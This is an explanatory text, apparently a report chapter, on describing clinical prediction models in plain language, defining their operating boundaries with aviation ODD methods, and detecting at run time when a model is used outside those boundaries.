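The short structured description began outside medicine. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that every released model should come with a page or two on its intended use, its data and its performance in different groups of people. One example card described a program that detects smiles in photographs. Splitting the results by age and sex showed that its reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall error rate would not have shown.

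Sendak, Gao and colleagues adapted the idea for hospital staff in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). Their one-page "Model Facts" label resembles the label on a medicine, with directions and warnings as well as data and results. The label they completed for a sepsis model at Duke University Hospital warned clinicians that the model did not explain high scores, and that other hospitals should not use the model without evaluating it first.

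The FDA's draft guidance for devices offers the model card as an option and includes a completed example. In the example, an invented neural network screens adults for "Disease X" using ten seconds of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The developer trained it on 30,000 patients and tested it on 25,000 at five health systems, where its sensitivity was 84%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 55%. The card lists the four compatible ECG machines. It includes warnings that a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient and that only 10% of participants were under 40. Each new hospital either runs the model for a month on some of its patients or supplies past records, so that the developer can first measure its performance there.

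The public summary that accompanies the card restates the percentages as numbers of patients. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the model finds 168 of them. It also wrongly flags 136 of the 800 who don't have it. This is the most useful passage for a doctor, but the card itself has only the percentages.

The example has other gaps. The developer left patients with pacemakers out of the test, but the indications for use cover anyone over 22 and don't mention pacemakers. A doctor would have to find the exclusion further down and infer that the model's performance in these patients is unknown. The training hospitals are called A and B and the test sites A to E, so a reader can't tell whether two of the test sites also supplied training data. The positive predictive value holds only if 20% of the people screened have the disease. If only 2% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity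 would give 17 true positives and 167 false ones per 1,000 patients, and only 9% of positive results would be right.

The FDA had not finalised this draft by mid-July 2026, when its website still labelled the document "Draft". The final version was on the FDA's B-list for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* describes the B-list as documents that the FDA's device centre intends to publish "as resources permit". On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. For now, developers should treat the card as a proposal.

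The FDA writes in the draft that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. Developers should aim for understanding, since more trust helps only if the model is trustworthy.

### Describing the model without mathematics

A reader who knows no statistics can still learn what a model predicts, what information it uses, how its developers built it and what its score does not mean.

The prediction is the easiest of these to describe inaccurately, because the natural word for it is usually too broad. The ward model's description should name transfer to intensive care and death within 24 hours, not "deterioration".

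The description can list inputs by group, such as vital signs and blood results, with the full list available elsewhere. It should single out any input that reflects a staff decision, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model, so that a doctor doesn't mistake the alert for an independent second opinion.

In describing the method, naming the technique matters less than explaining how it affects the score the reader sees. Suppose the ward model, like eCARTv5, uses gradient-boosted trees. The term would mean nothing to most nurses, but they could use this sentence: "The score depends on many cut-offs, so it can jump after a small change in one reading." A nurse who knows this will look at the patient before concluding from a jump in the score that he has suddenly become much sicker.

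Developers should avoid verbs that make the model sound like a colleague. A nurse would expect anyone who "recognises a deteriorating patient" to notice that the patient is confused, but the model can't take this into account unless confusion is one of its 24 inputs. Comparing the model to a nurse who has seen 120,000 patients would also mislead, because that nurse would not make the mistake about asthma that the pneumonia models made.

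Developers should warn against the misreadings of a score that would change a patient's care, since they can't list everything the score doesn't mean. For eCARTv5, the obvious misreading is that a score of 93 means a 93% risk. The ward model gives a percentage, so the greater danger is that staff will check on a patient less often because the percentage is low.

### Describing the limits of the training data

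The number of events in a dataset is usually more informative than its total size, which developers like to state. If about 2% of the ward model's 120,000 admissions ended in intensive care or death, the model had about 2,400 examples of what it is meant to predict. Some patients were admitted more than once, so "120,000 patients" would be wrong.

Developers have to say which groups are missing from the data, because readers can't infer this from a list of who is included. A nurse told that the records came from adults at three teaching hospitals probably won't ask whether maternity wards were left out. Developers should also mention groups that are present but small. The FDA's draft gives the example of a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A user would want to know how few there were when the model suggests that form as a diagnosis.

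The description should also state the period the development data cover. The draft's list of what labelling should cover about development data omits this, and the Disease X card gives no dates for its records. The ward model's records run from 2018 to 2022, so they include the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many ward patients had a new disease and intensive-care beds were sometimes scarce. The model may have learned patterns from those months that no longer hold.

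A description should also explain how the developers decided which patients had the outcome. The Disease X summary does this well by defining the disease as a heart wall at least 15 mm thick on an ultrasound scan taken within 30 days of the ECG. This definition is specific enough for a cardiologist to judge whether she agrees with it.

Developers find it hardest to write about what nobody has tested, because it reads like an admission of failure, and the wording needs care. "No difference between men and women" may mean that the developers compared them and found no difference, or that they never compared them. A busy doctor may read "Not validated in pregnancy" as missing paperwork. "Nobody has tested this score on pregnant women" is harder to misread.

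### Two descriptions of the ward model

A developer in a hurry might describe the ward model like this:

> Our advanced AI identifies patients at risk before they deteriorate. Trained on 120,000 patients at leading hospitals, it continuously analyses each patient's chart and is 94% accurate. It supports faster, better decisions but does not replace clinical judgement.

Most of this is defensible, so such text passes legal review. The accuracy figure is correct, but a program that never gave an alert would score higher. "Deterioration" is too broad, "patients" should be "admissions", and "leading hospitals" omits that there were only three, all in cities. The reminder about clinical judgement is no use to a nurse who hasn't been told that four in five alerts are false and that the model misses 40% of the patients it should find.

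An adequate description needs a few more invented facts. The developers left out maternity wards, and they tested the finished model on 20,000 admissions to the same three hospitals in 2023. They could then write:

> This score is for nurses and doctors looking after adults on general wards. It estimates how likely a patient is to move to intensive care or die within 24 hours. Getting worse but recovering on the ward does not count. The score uses 24 chart entries, mostly vital signs and blood results, and the screen marks any that are missing or old. A computer program built the score by comparing past patients' charts with what happened to them. The charts came from 120,000 admissions to three city teaching hospitals from 2018 to 2022, excluding maternity wards. Nobody can trace exactly why a particular patient gets a high score. We tested the score only on 20,000 later admissions to the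 same hospitals. Of every 1,000 patients, each scored once, 20 moved to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The score gave an alert for 12 of them and missed 8. It also gave 49 false alerts, so about one alert in five was right. A patient without an alert can still get worse. Some patients may score low because patients like them usually get extra care, so a low score is never a reason to reduce care. Nobody has tested whether using the score helps patients.

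The opening sentence gives the intended users and patients, so a nurse in the children's hospital knows that the model isn't for her. The prediction comes next, with the period it covers, because a score for the next 24 hours is little help in deciding whether a patient can safely go home on Friday. The sentence about patients who recover on the ward explains how the developers labelled outcomes and prepares staff for alerts that count as false even though the patient was ill. The description then lists the inputs and says that the screen will show which values are missing, because these differ from patient to patient and a fixed page can't list them.

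Readers learn from "A computer program built the score" that no panel of doctors chose the rules. Saying that nobody can trace a particular score should keep staff from assuming they can get the reasons by asking. The sentence about the charts includes their number, the kind of hospital, the period and the main omission, so a doctor at a small rural hospital can see how much her patients differ from those in the data.

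The words "and nowhere else" are probably the most important in the description for a hospital thinking of buying the model. "Each scored once" gives the unit, without which the sensitivity would be ambiguous. The next three sentences use counts out of the same 1,000 patients, so readers can compare them without arithmetic. They report missed cases before false alerts because staff will notice the false alerts themselves, but nothing on the screen will show them that the model missed a case.

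The last paragraph covers the misreadings most likely to hurt someone. Its first sentence is there because a nurse might relax when there is no alert. The second is about the asthma problem, and it uses "may" because the developers haven't checked whether their model has it. The final sentence is included because readers easily mistake a tested score for one that is known to save lives.

This description on its own would still fall short of the FDA's standard for exempt software. It doesn't list the 24 inputs, break the results down by hospital, sex or ethnicity, or explain how staff should take measurements. That information would take several more pages.

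### Does plain language oversimplify?

A statistician could object to almost every sentence in the longer description. "About one alert in five was right" is true only where about 2% of patients have the event. The description also omits confidence intervals. The 20,000 test admissions would include only about 400 events, so the 60% sensitivity is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The joint principles support part of this objection, since the MHRA and its partners recommend plain language only "in some cases" and accept technical language for specialised clinical users.

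Technical language can mislead as easily as plain language. "94% accurate" and "missed 8 of 20" are both simple and true, but only the first gives a false impression. A simple version is acceptable if it would lead readers only to decisions that the full version would support. "One in five" is acceptable for a nurse at a hospital much like the three in the data, but not for a committee at a hospital where the event is rarer.

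Developers can therefore write the description in layers, each for readers with different decisions to make. Layering also fits the FDA's advice to put the most important information first.

| Reader | Contents of the layer |
|---|---|
| Nurse with an alert in front of her | The patient's latest readings, anything missing or old, and a reminder that about one alert in five is right |
| Ward staff in training | The description of about 200 words |
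| Committee choosing a model | Results for each hospital and patient group, at several thresholds, with confidence intervals and calibration |
| Data specialist or accident investigator | The outcome definition as programmed, all 24 inputs, the type of model and the handling of missing values |

Each layer of the description should include any fact that would change what its readers do. Developers may be tempted to move bad news to a layer that few people open. If a developer put the missed cases in the committee's file and the benefits on the ward poster, the poster would mislead nurses even though everything had been disclosed. All the layers should carry the same version number, because retraining can make one of them out of date while the others stay correct.

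Developers can test whether a short description leaves out too much. They could have twenty nurses read it, take it away, and then ask them how many of the next ten alerts are likely to be right and what they would do about a patient who has a low score but looks ill. If most nurses wrongly answer "nine" to the first question, the description has failed, even if every sentence in it is true.

Better wording can't fix some problems. If the developers found that the ward model missed most patients with a particular disease, they could describe the fault plainly, but nurses would still have to catch those patients without its help. The FDA also warns in its draft that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

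## Which operating boundaries must be stated?

A doctor can learn from the ward model's description where its data came from, but she still has to judge whether her patients are similar enough. Operating boundaries make this easier by turning facts about the data into conditions she can check. The car industry developed a way to list such conditions for self-driving vehicles, and aviation engineers have adapted it to machine-learned components.

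### From a system's purpose to the limits of its model

In the car industry, the operational design domain (ODD) covers the whole vehicle. EASA uses ODD only for the learned component inside a system, and uses operational domain (OD) for the complete system, such as a collision warning system with its receivers, display and pilot. EASA wants developers to define both and to trace the parameters of the ODD back to the OD, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

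*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, 2026) tries out the framework it proposes on PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The conventional version looks up its advice in precalculated tables, which are difficult to store on certified aircraft computers because of their size. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress these tables.

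The developers begin with a concept of operations that everyone involved can understand. It describes the current system and its shortcomings, the proposed system, the division of work between people and software, and several situations step by step. Some of those situations must fall outside the intended conditions, so that readers can see what the fallback is.

The OD comes next. It is a table in which each row is a condition that the developers mark as included or excluded. The conditions cover fixed surroundings, the weather and outside connections, and everything that moves, including the aircraft. PYCASX's table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes all adverse weather. Developers who leave a condition out of the table assume it has no effect on the system, and Werner and colleagues want them to check that assumption.

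The developers then break the system down into functions to see which need a learned component. In PYCASX, neural networks help only with working out the best manoeuvre. Conventional equipment locates the other aircraft and announces the advice.

Only then do they write the ODD. They go through the OD row by row, drop the conditions that can't affect the learned component, and convert the others into the form in which the component receives them. For example, the network that recommends climbs and descents doesn't need the altitude of either aircraft, only the difference between them. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network considers at most the next 60 seconds, so the largest difference that matters is

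(5,000 + 5,000) feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet.

The developers add conditions that arise from the sensors and ask independent experts to check the result. The ODD table also has two columns that the OD table lacks, one for the source of each value and one for its distribution, meaning how often each value occurs.

Werner and colleagues' ODD for the network that recommends turns has 16 rows. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the consortium that studied datasets for EASA, had six. The earlier one didn't specify the type of aircraft, so it included helicopters, whether or not that was intended.

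Some of the 16 rows unrealistically set the pilot's reaction time or the satellite-navigation error to zero. But because these assumptions are in the table, readers can see that a real pilot, who needs time to react, is outside the ODD. Most of the distribution column is still blank because the developers have yet to collect the data needed to fill it.

The rules that will follow EASA's guidance are still in draft. In November 2025 the agency proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet answered them in September, and a second proposal will apply the specifications to individual branches of aviation. EASA has also released a draft third issue of the guidance, which adds systems that may operate with no person present.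 In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA keeps the guidance's central idea and asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain".

### What a list of ranges leaves out

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, show how a list of ranges can be wrong even when every number in it is correct. Their example is a machine-learning component for take-off, whose operational design domain (ODD) covers speeds from a standstill to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

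The designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above because there are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on. The rest of the component has to keep those lower take-offs away from the model. The speed limit of Mach 0.4 is harder to interpret, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they forgot a requirement and will find out in service. Nobody can tell which from the number alone, so designers should record the reason for each limit.

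Ranges set separately for each parameter can also allow impossible combinations. A standstill at 15,000 feet is within the speed and altitude ranges, but Kaakai and colleagues point out that no airport has a runway that high. In other cases, the acceptable range of one parameter depends on another. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table can't express such dependencies, or conditions that develop over time. A hospital would have the same difficulty, because a heart rate of 110 means something different in a 20-year-old with a fever than in an 85-year-old who has been asleep.

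The most troublesome fault in an ODD is a missing parameter. The take-off ODD doesn't include air temperature. In warm air, an aircraft at a given speed has a lower Mach number, so the model receives a value that looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions. The ward model would have a similar problem in a hospital 3,000 metres above sea level, where healthy people have less oxygen in their blood. The scores could be wrong even if every reading were within its range. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in use may not detect such cases, because engineers who knew how to detect them would have included the parameter in the ODD.

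Mistakes with units can go unnoticed. In one example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the operational design domain, into 2,000 feet, which is inside it. On a ward, someone might enter a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms. Either weight is plausible, so the boundaries should specify the units as well as the range.

A range does not show how often each value occurs. A test on patients aged 18 to 95 may have included very few over 90. Its overall result is an average over all the patients tested, and Werner and colleagues note that such a result applies to later data only if those data follow the same distribution.

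### Works, fails or not tested

PYCASX's table excludes adverse weather, but the word "exclude" leaves unclear whether the system failed in such weather or was never tested in it. The ward model's boundaries should distinguish conditions where the model failed from those where it wasn't tested, because a hospital would respond differently to each.

Developers need to set a standard before they can claim that a model works under some condition. The ward model's developers might decide that a sensitivity below 50% is unacceptable. They could then delete four of the 24 inputs from their test records, which contain 400 events, and find that the model still alerts for 224 of the events, or 56%. With eight inputs deleted, it alerts for only 140, or 35%. So the model meets the standard with four inputs missing and fails it with eight, but nobody has tested it with six.

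Too small a test can't support either claim. A group that makes up 5% of the 20,000 test admissions would have about 1,000 admissions and 20 events. If the model gave an alert for 12 of those, its sensitivity would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to 81%. The true figure could easily be on either side of 50%. To narrow the margin to ten points either way, the developers would need n events, where

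n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92.

At an event rate of 2%, that is about 4,600 admissions from this group. Until the developers have that many, they should list the group as not tested and publish the result from the small sample beside it.

They also have to decide what readers should assume about conditions that aren't listed. In Werner and colleagues' table, an unlisted condition is one that supposedly makes no difference. That convention would be dangerous in a hospital, because a list that didn't mention pregnancy would imply that the score works equally well in pregnant women. The ward model's list should therefore begin with a statement that nobody has tested any condition it doesn't mention.

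### The ward model's boundaries

Kaakai and colleagues leave a comparison with healthcare to future work. A hospital differs from an aircraft because it can't choose which patients arrive, and no law of motion limits how their condition may change, but the same steps apply. The concept of operations is that an alert brings a nurse to a patient sooner. The OD covers the whole ward, with its staff, monitors and record software, and the ODD covers the patients and the 24 inputs the model receives about them.

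The first boundary to state is the patient population, because the same reading can mean different things in different people. Children breathe faster than adults, and pregnancy raises the heart rate. The description should also state what care those patients are receiving, because someone who has chosen end-of-life care will probably die on the ward, and an alert about it would not help anyone.

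Site and equipment boundaries cover everything that affects how a reading gets into the record or how an event comes about. A different monitor may measure oxygen slightly differently. A shortage of intensive-care beds reduces transfers, so a given score no longer corresponds to the same chance of transfer.

Developers need to state the range, unit and maximum acceptable age of each input reading, and how many readings may be missing. Missing values are a particular problem because they are often informative. Doctors order some blood tests mainly when they are worried, so the model may have learned that patients without a result tend to do well. At a hospital that orders the test for everybody, hardly any results would be missing, and patients with a result would be healthier on average than those with a result in the training data.

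The description should state the target and the time horizon because staff will be tempted to apply the score beyond them, for example by using a 24-hour score to plan a discharge. It should also state the alert threshold, since the reported sensitivity and specificity apply only at the threshold the developers tested. A hospital can't just copy another hospital's threshold, as the revised Epic sepsis model showed.

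Boundaries on the user and the workflow describe conditions on the ward where the model is used. An accurate alert is useless if the nurse who receives it can't leave another patient for an hour. Developers should therefore state how quickly they assume someone will reach the patient after an alert.

The software version matters because scores can change after retraining, or after an update to the hospital's record software changes how staff enter readings. The period the data cover also matters, because treatments and patients change even when the software doesn't.

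Excluded uses need a separate entry, because a hospital could meet all the other conditions and still use the score for the wrong decision. The entry should name the most tempting misuses, especially withdrawing care from patients with low scores, which was the danger in the asthma case.

Finally, the description should state what staff should do when a condition isn't met. Werner and colleagues' method requires operators to switch the system off or not use it. That isn't enough on a ward, because a patient outside the boundaries still needs monitoring, so staff need a fallback. It must also be something they can still do, since nurses who haven't added up a NEWS score for three years may be slow at it when the software fails.

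The table applies these classes to the ward model. The limits and results in it are invented.

| Class | Boundary | Evidence | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults on general wards, excluding pregnant women and patients receiving end-of-life care | Works in these adults; not tested in the excluded groups | Show no score; use the observation chart meant for that group |
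| Site and equipment | The three hospitals in the test, with the monitors they used in 2023 | Works there; not tested elsewhere | Test on local records before turning on alerts |
| Event rate | 1% to 3% of patients, each scored once | Works at 1%, 2% and 3%, the rates at the three hospitals | Recalculate the share of correct alerts and reconsider the threshold |
| Input ranges | For example, 4 to 60 breaths per minute, recorded in the past 6 hours | Works within the range; not tested outside it | Measure again; if the reading is right, go by the patient and not the score |
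| Missing data | No more than 4 of the 24 inputs missing | Works with 4 missing; fails with 8; not tested in between | Show no score, and list the missing inputs |
| Target and horizon | Transfer to intensive care or death in the next 24 hours | Works for 24 hours; not tested for longer | Do not use the score |
| Alert threshold | A risk of 8% | Works at 8%; not tested at other settings | Retest before changing it |
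| User and workflow | A nurse who can reach the patient within 30 minutes | Benefit to patients not tested | Send the alert to someone who can |
| Version and data period | Version 2.1, built on records from 2018 to 2022 | Works on records from 2023; not tested on later ones | Retest after any retraining or change in record software |
| Excluded uses | Reducing observations, planning discharge, setting staff numbers, refusing intensive care | Not tested | Make the decision without the score |

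A hospital elsewhere would be outside the boundary in the second row on the day it bought the model. This matches the evidence, and the last column gives the hospital a way to come within the boundary. The ward nurse doesn't need most of the table, mainly just the excluded uses and what to do when there is no score. The software can enforce the rows on missing data and input ranges, and the purchasing committee can deal with the site, the event rate and the threshold before anyone sees an alert.

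### Why the event rate is a boundary

Developers often leave the event rate out of their conditions of use, perhaps because it isn't an input and nobody on the ward can see it. Yet the share of correct alerts depends on it. If p is the event rate, this share, the positive predictive value, is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The ward model's sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 95%. At a hospital where the event occurs in only 0.5% of cases, such as one that mostly does planned operations on fairly healthy people, 10,000 cases would include 50 with the event. The model would give correct alerts for 30 of those and false alerts for about 498 of the other 9,950 cases.

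| Event rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 cases | False alerts per 10,000 cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 498 | 6% |

Nurses at the second hospital would answer almost as many alerts as those at the first, but only about one in 18 alerts would be correct, compared with one in five at the first.

A hospital can also work backwards from the share of correct alerts that it is prepared to accept. The formula rearranges to

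p / (1 − p) = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − specificity) / sensitivity].

If nurses would start ignoring the alerts once fewer than one in ten were correct, the right-hand side is (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.05 / 0.6), or about 0.0093. The lowest acceptable event rate is therefore about 0.9%, close to the lower limit in the table.

An upper limit on the event rate is also useful, because at higher rates a committee that looked only at the positive predictive value would think the model had improved, even though it missed more events. At an event rate of 5%, a larger share of the alerts would be correct, but the model would miss 20 events per 1,000 patients instead of 8.

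The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. A hospital with fewer events probably has different patients, whose illnesses may be easier or harder to detect. So the formula can show that a hospital is clearly outside the boundary, but only a local test can show that it is inside. The hospital must also calculate its event rate per patient, as the developers did, not per hourly score.

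### Why separate ranges are not enough

Developers can test the full range of every input and still miss most of the combinations in which the inputs occur. Take ten of the ward model's inputs and divide each into five bands, from very low to very high. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

If each of the 120,000 training admissions supplied one set of readings, and each set fell into a different combination, they would cover 1.2% of all possible combinations. The 20,000 test admissions would cover at most 0.2%. The real figures would be much lower, because many patients have similar readings. Scoring each patient repeatedly would raise them only a little, since one patient's readings tend to stay close together.

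This is a problem for aviation too, because EASA's guidance calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend and has only five inputs. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bands, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. The fifth input, the previous advice, has nine possible values, which brings the total to 55,296,000 combinations.

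Two of the inputs were first fixed at single values. One was the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flies level in all the scenarios. The second was the previous advice, because it doesn't describe where the aircraft are. This left 192,000 combinations of input values.

Then they used physics to remove combinations that can't lead to a collision. Their own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and they count a separation of 100 feet or less as a near miss. With time τ remaining, the largest difference in altitude that still matters is

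h_max = min(1,500 feet, 100 feet + 3,200 feet per minute × τ).

With ten seconds left, this comes to about 633 feet, and aircraft further apart than that can't get close enough in time. At about 26 seconds or more, the full 1,500-foot range matters. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which reduced the total to 76,416.

Finally, they found that 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%, occurred in 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure doesn't count against VerticalCAS. Engineers can use the list of the 74,415 combinations that did not occur to create new simulations until every combination is covered.

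Covering every combination still wouldn't show that the system is safe, because a combination counts as covered once a single scenario falls into it, even if the system gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient. They add that covering the inputs doesn't guarantee even coverage of the network's internal calculations, where very different situations may look nearly alike. They present the study as a proof of concept on a small system.

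The claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination is open to question. Fixing two inputs removed 99.7% of the original combinations, and physical constraints then removed 60% of the rest. Aircraft don't always fly level, so covering all 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about a climbing intruder. Encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart may also matter, because a pilot descending away from danger with a minute left still has time to climb back into it, and a faulty network might advise that.

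Medicine has fewer ways to reduce the number of combinations that need testing. Some combinations are impossible, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic, but no equation separates the patients who can deteriorate from those who can't. Even if doctors could rule out 99% of the ward model's combinations, the remaining 97,656 would outnumber the test admissions almost five to one. Developers also can't simulate the missing patients as easily as Stefani and colleagues can simulate encounters.

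Covering pairs of inputs is more realistic. The model's 24 inputs form 276 pairs. If each input is divided into five bands, every pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 6,900. The developers could publish a list of the combinations that had fewer than, say, 50 test patients. A doctor might learn from it that the developers had hardly tested the model on very old patients with very low blood pressure. The list wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only when three particular readings occur together.

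EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage as well, according to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. This companion study deals with the distributions. For each parameter, developers establish how often each value should occur, preferably from real-world data, or else from simulations, a physical assumption or expert opinion. They then compare these expected shares P with the shares Q in the test data, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

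D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

The measure is zero if the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues suggest rating values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a failure. These limits are their own guidance, not EASA's.

They are also rather lenient. If 30% of a hospital's patients are over 80, compared with only 15% of the test patients, then, with natural logarithms,

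D = 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.15) + 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.85) ≈ 0.07.

This counts as "good" even though the test data has half as many people over 80 as it should. The method also checks each parameter separately, so test data with the right shares of people over 80 and people with heart failure could still include almost nobody with both. For a hospital, a plain count of test patients and events in each important group would be easier to understand and would make gaps in the test data harder to hide.

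### Who loses when boundaries are narrow?

Detailed boundaries can protect a developer better than they protect patients. A developer who wants to avoid blame can exclude so many people that most failures fall outside the boundaries, and each exclusion may look reasonable. If ten conditions each exclude 5% of patients, and the exclusions are unrelated, the share of patients who meet all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

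A hospital that used such a model in all its wards would be using it outside its operating boundaries for two patients in five, and might be held responsible for the results.

Developers should publish what share of the intended patients meets every operating condition, and what share of the events occurs among those patients. The share of events matters more, because the sickest patients may be the most likely to fall outside the boundaries. For example, Epic's advice to disregard some first-hour scores left out 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A committee that sees such a figure can refuse to buy the model, or ask why a product for adults on general wards excludes so many of them.

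The other complaint is that operating boundaries can be unfair to the people they exclude, who get no benefit from the model even if it would have worked for them. Developers exclude pregnant women because they have too little data about them, and then collect no more data because pregnant women are excluded. The same can happen to people with rare diseases and patients of small rural hospitals.

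Widening the claim without evidence might not help these patients, since they would be the first to be harmed if the model failed. But developers can collect data from outside the boundary they claim. Both Werner and colleagues and Kaakai and colleagues allow a learned component's ODD to be larger than the OD of its system, because a broader range of data can make a model more robust. The ward model's developers could likewise add pregnant women's data to the training set, and calculate scores for these women without showing the scores to staff, without changing the boundary.

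If the event occurred in 0.5% of pregnant patients, developers would need about 18,400 admissions of pregnant patients to observe the 92 events required for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity. Few hospitals could supply that many on their own, so developers would have to pool records from several, and even pooled records may never be enough for the rarest conditions.

Doctors don't have to treat "not tested" as a prohibition. If the alert supplements the usual observations, the main risks of using it for an untested group are false alarms and false reassurance, and a hospital might reasonably accept them and record what happens. If the score would replace some of those observations, staff could fail to notice an event the model missed until it was too late, so the hospital should wait for evidence. If the developers have tested the model on a group and found that it fails, the hospital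 shouldn't use it for that group, either to supplement observations or to replace them.

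## How can anyone tell that a model is outside its boundaries?

The ward model will calculate a score for a pregnant woman, or for a patient whose breathing rate somebody mistyped, and the score will look like any other. A hospital therefore needs separate checks to tell when the model is outside its boundaries. Software can apply fixed rules to conditions that are easy to measure, and a statistical detector can flag inputs unlike those in the training data. Engineers call both run-time monitoring because they work while the model is in use. Staff can also track performance by comparing past scores with what happened to the patients.

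### Rules for measurable conditions

A rule compares a recorded value with a limit from the list of boundaries. If five of the ward model's 24 inputs are missing, or the breathing rate is nine hours old, the software shows no score. Rules like these are conventional software, so engineers can write requirements for them and test them. The software can also show the nurse the specific reason there is no score, and she may be able to fix the problem by measuring again.

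Rules cover only the conditions that someone listed and that the record contains. An early pregnancy, for example, may not be in the chart. Conditions that can't be measured directly need a stand-in. A hospital might use the ward to infer the type of patient, but this fails when maternity is full and a maternity patient gets a bed on a general ward.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A simple detector records how often each value of an input occurs in the training data and flags rare values. If it checks each input separately, it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. A measure called the Mahalanobis distance avoids this by taking account of how inputs vary together. For two inputs it is D, where

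D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

Here z₁ and z₂ are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them.

Suppose the correlation between systolic and diastolic blood pressure is 0.8 in the training data. A patient with both readings two standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. A second patient, with a systolic reading two standard deviations above average and a diastolic reading two below, has a distance of 6.3. Checking each reading against its own range would treat these patients alike, but a detector with a cut-off distance of 4 flags only the second, whose combination of readings is rare.

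A model can score an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. The old pneumonia models were trained on many patients with asthma, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged another such patient. A detector that checks only the model's inputs would also miss a shortage of intensive-care beds, which changes the chance of transfer without changing those inputs.

### Tracking performance over time

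A difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, or drift if it develops gradually. Checks on individual patients can miss it. If the average age on a ward rises from 68 to 75, each patient may still look ordinary.

A hospital can track its monthly mix of patients and number of alerts without waiting for outcomes. The ward model normally gives 61 alerts per 1,000 patients, so a monthly rate of 120 would be a reason to look for a cause, such as a new type of monitor. These figures can't show whether the model has become less accurate.

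Measuring accuracy takes longer. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients a month, 20 events occur among them, and the model's sensitivity drops from 60% to 45%. The model would then give correct alerts for about 9 events a month instead of 12, but chance alone typically shifts the monthly count by about two. Over six months, the expected count would be 54 instead of 72, and chance would typically shift it by only about five, so the drop would be fairly clear. By then the model would have missed 18 more events than it would have at 60% sensitivity.

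A useful model can also appear to get worse when staff act on its alerts. Suppose nurses respond to the 12 correct alerts per 1,000 patients and prevent four of the events. Those four alerts now count as false. Only 16 events are recorded, 8 of them with alerts, so the measured sensitivity falls to 50% and the positive predictive value falls from 20% to 13%. To tell this apart from a real decline, the hospital would need to record what nurses did after each alert.

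### Flight tests with an air-taxi camera

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center tested rules and a statistical detector on a learned model for air taxis. The model looks for people on the landing area in images from an onboard camera, and the aircraft must not land if anyone is there. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve flights in October 2022 that used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins for people.

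The team set the model's ODD from the available training images and engineering judgement, then deliberately flew outside it.

| Condition | Model's ODD | Test flights |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | 10 to 80 m |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | 5 or 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | Vertical, or tilted 45° forward or backward |
| Location | Mapped areas of one airfield | The same airfield |

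Software on the drone checked these conditions with rules. Even height had to be calculated. Satellite positioning doesn't give the distance to the ground, so the software subtracted the terrain height shown on a map from the satellite altitude. The location rule was partly an indirect check on the background in the camera's view, which is fairly uniform on the airfield but includes trees, streets and cars beyond it.

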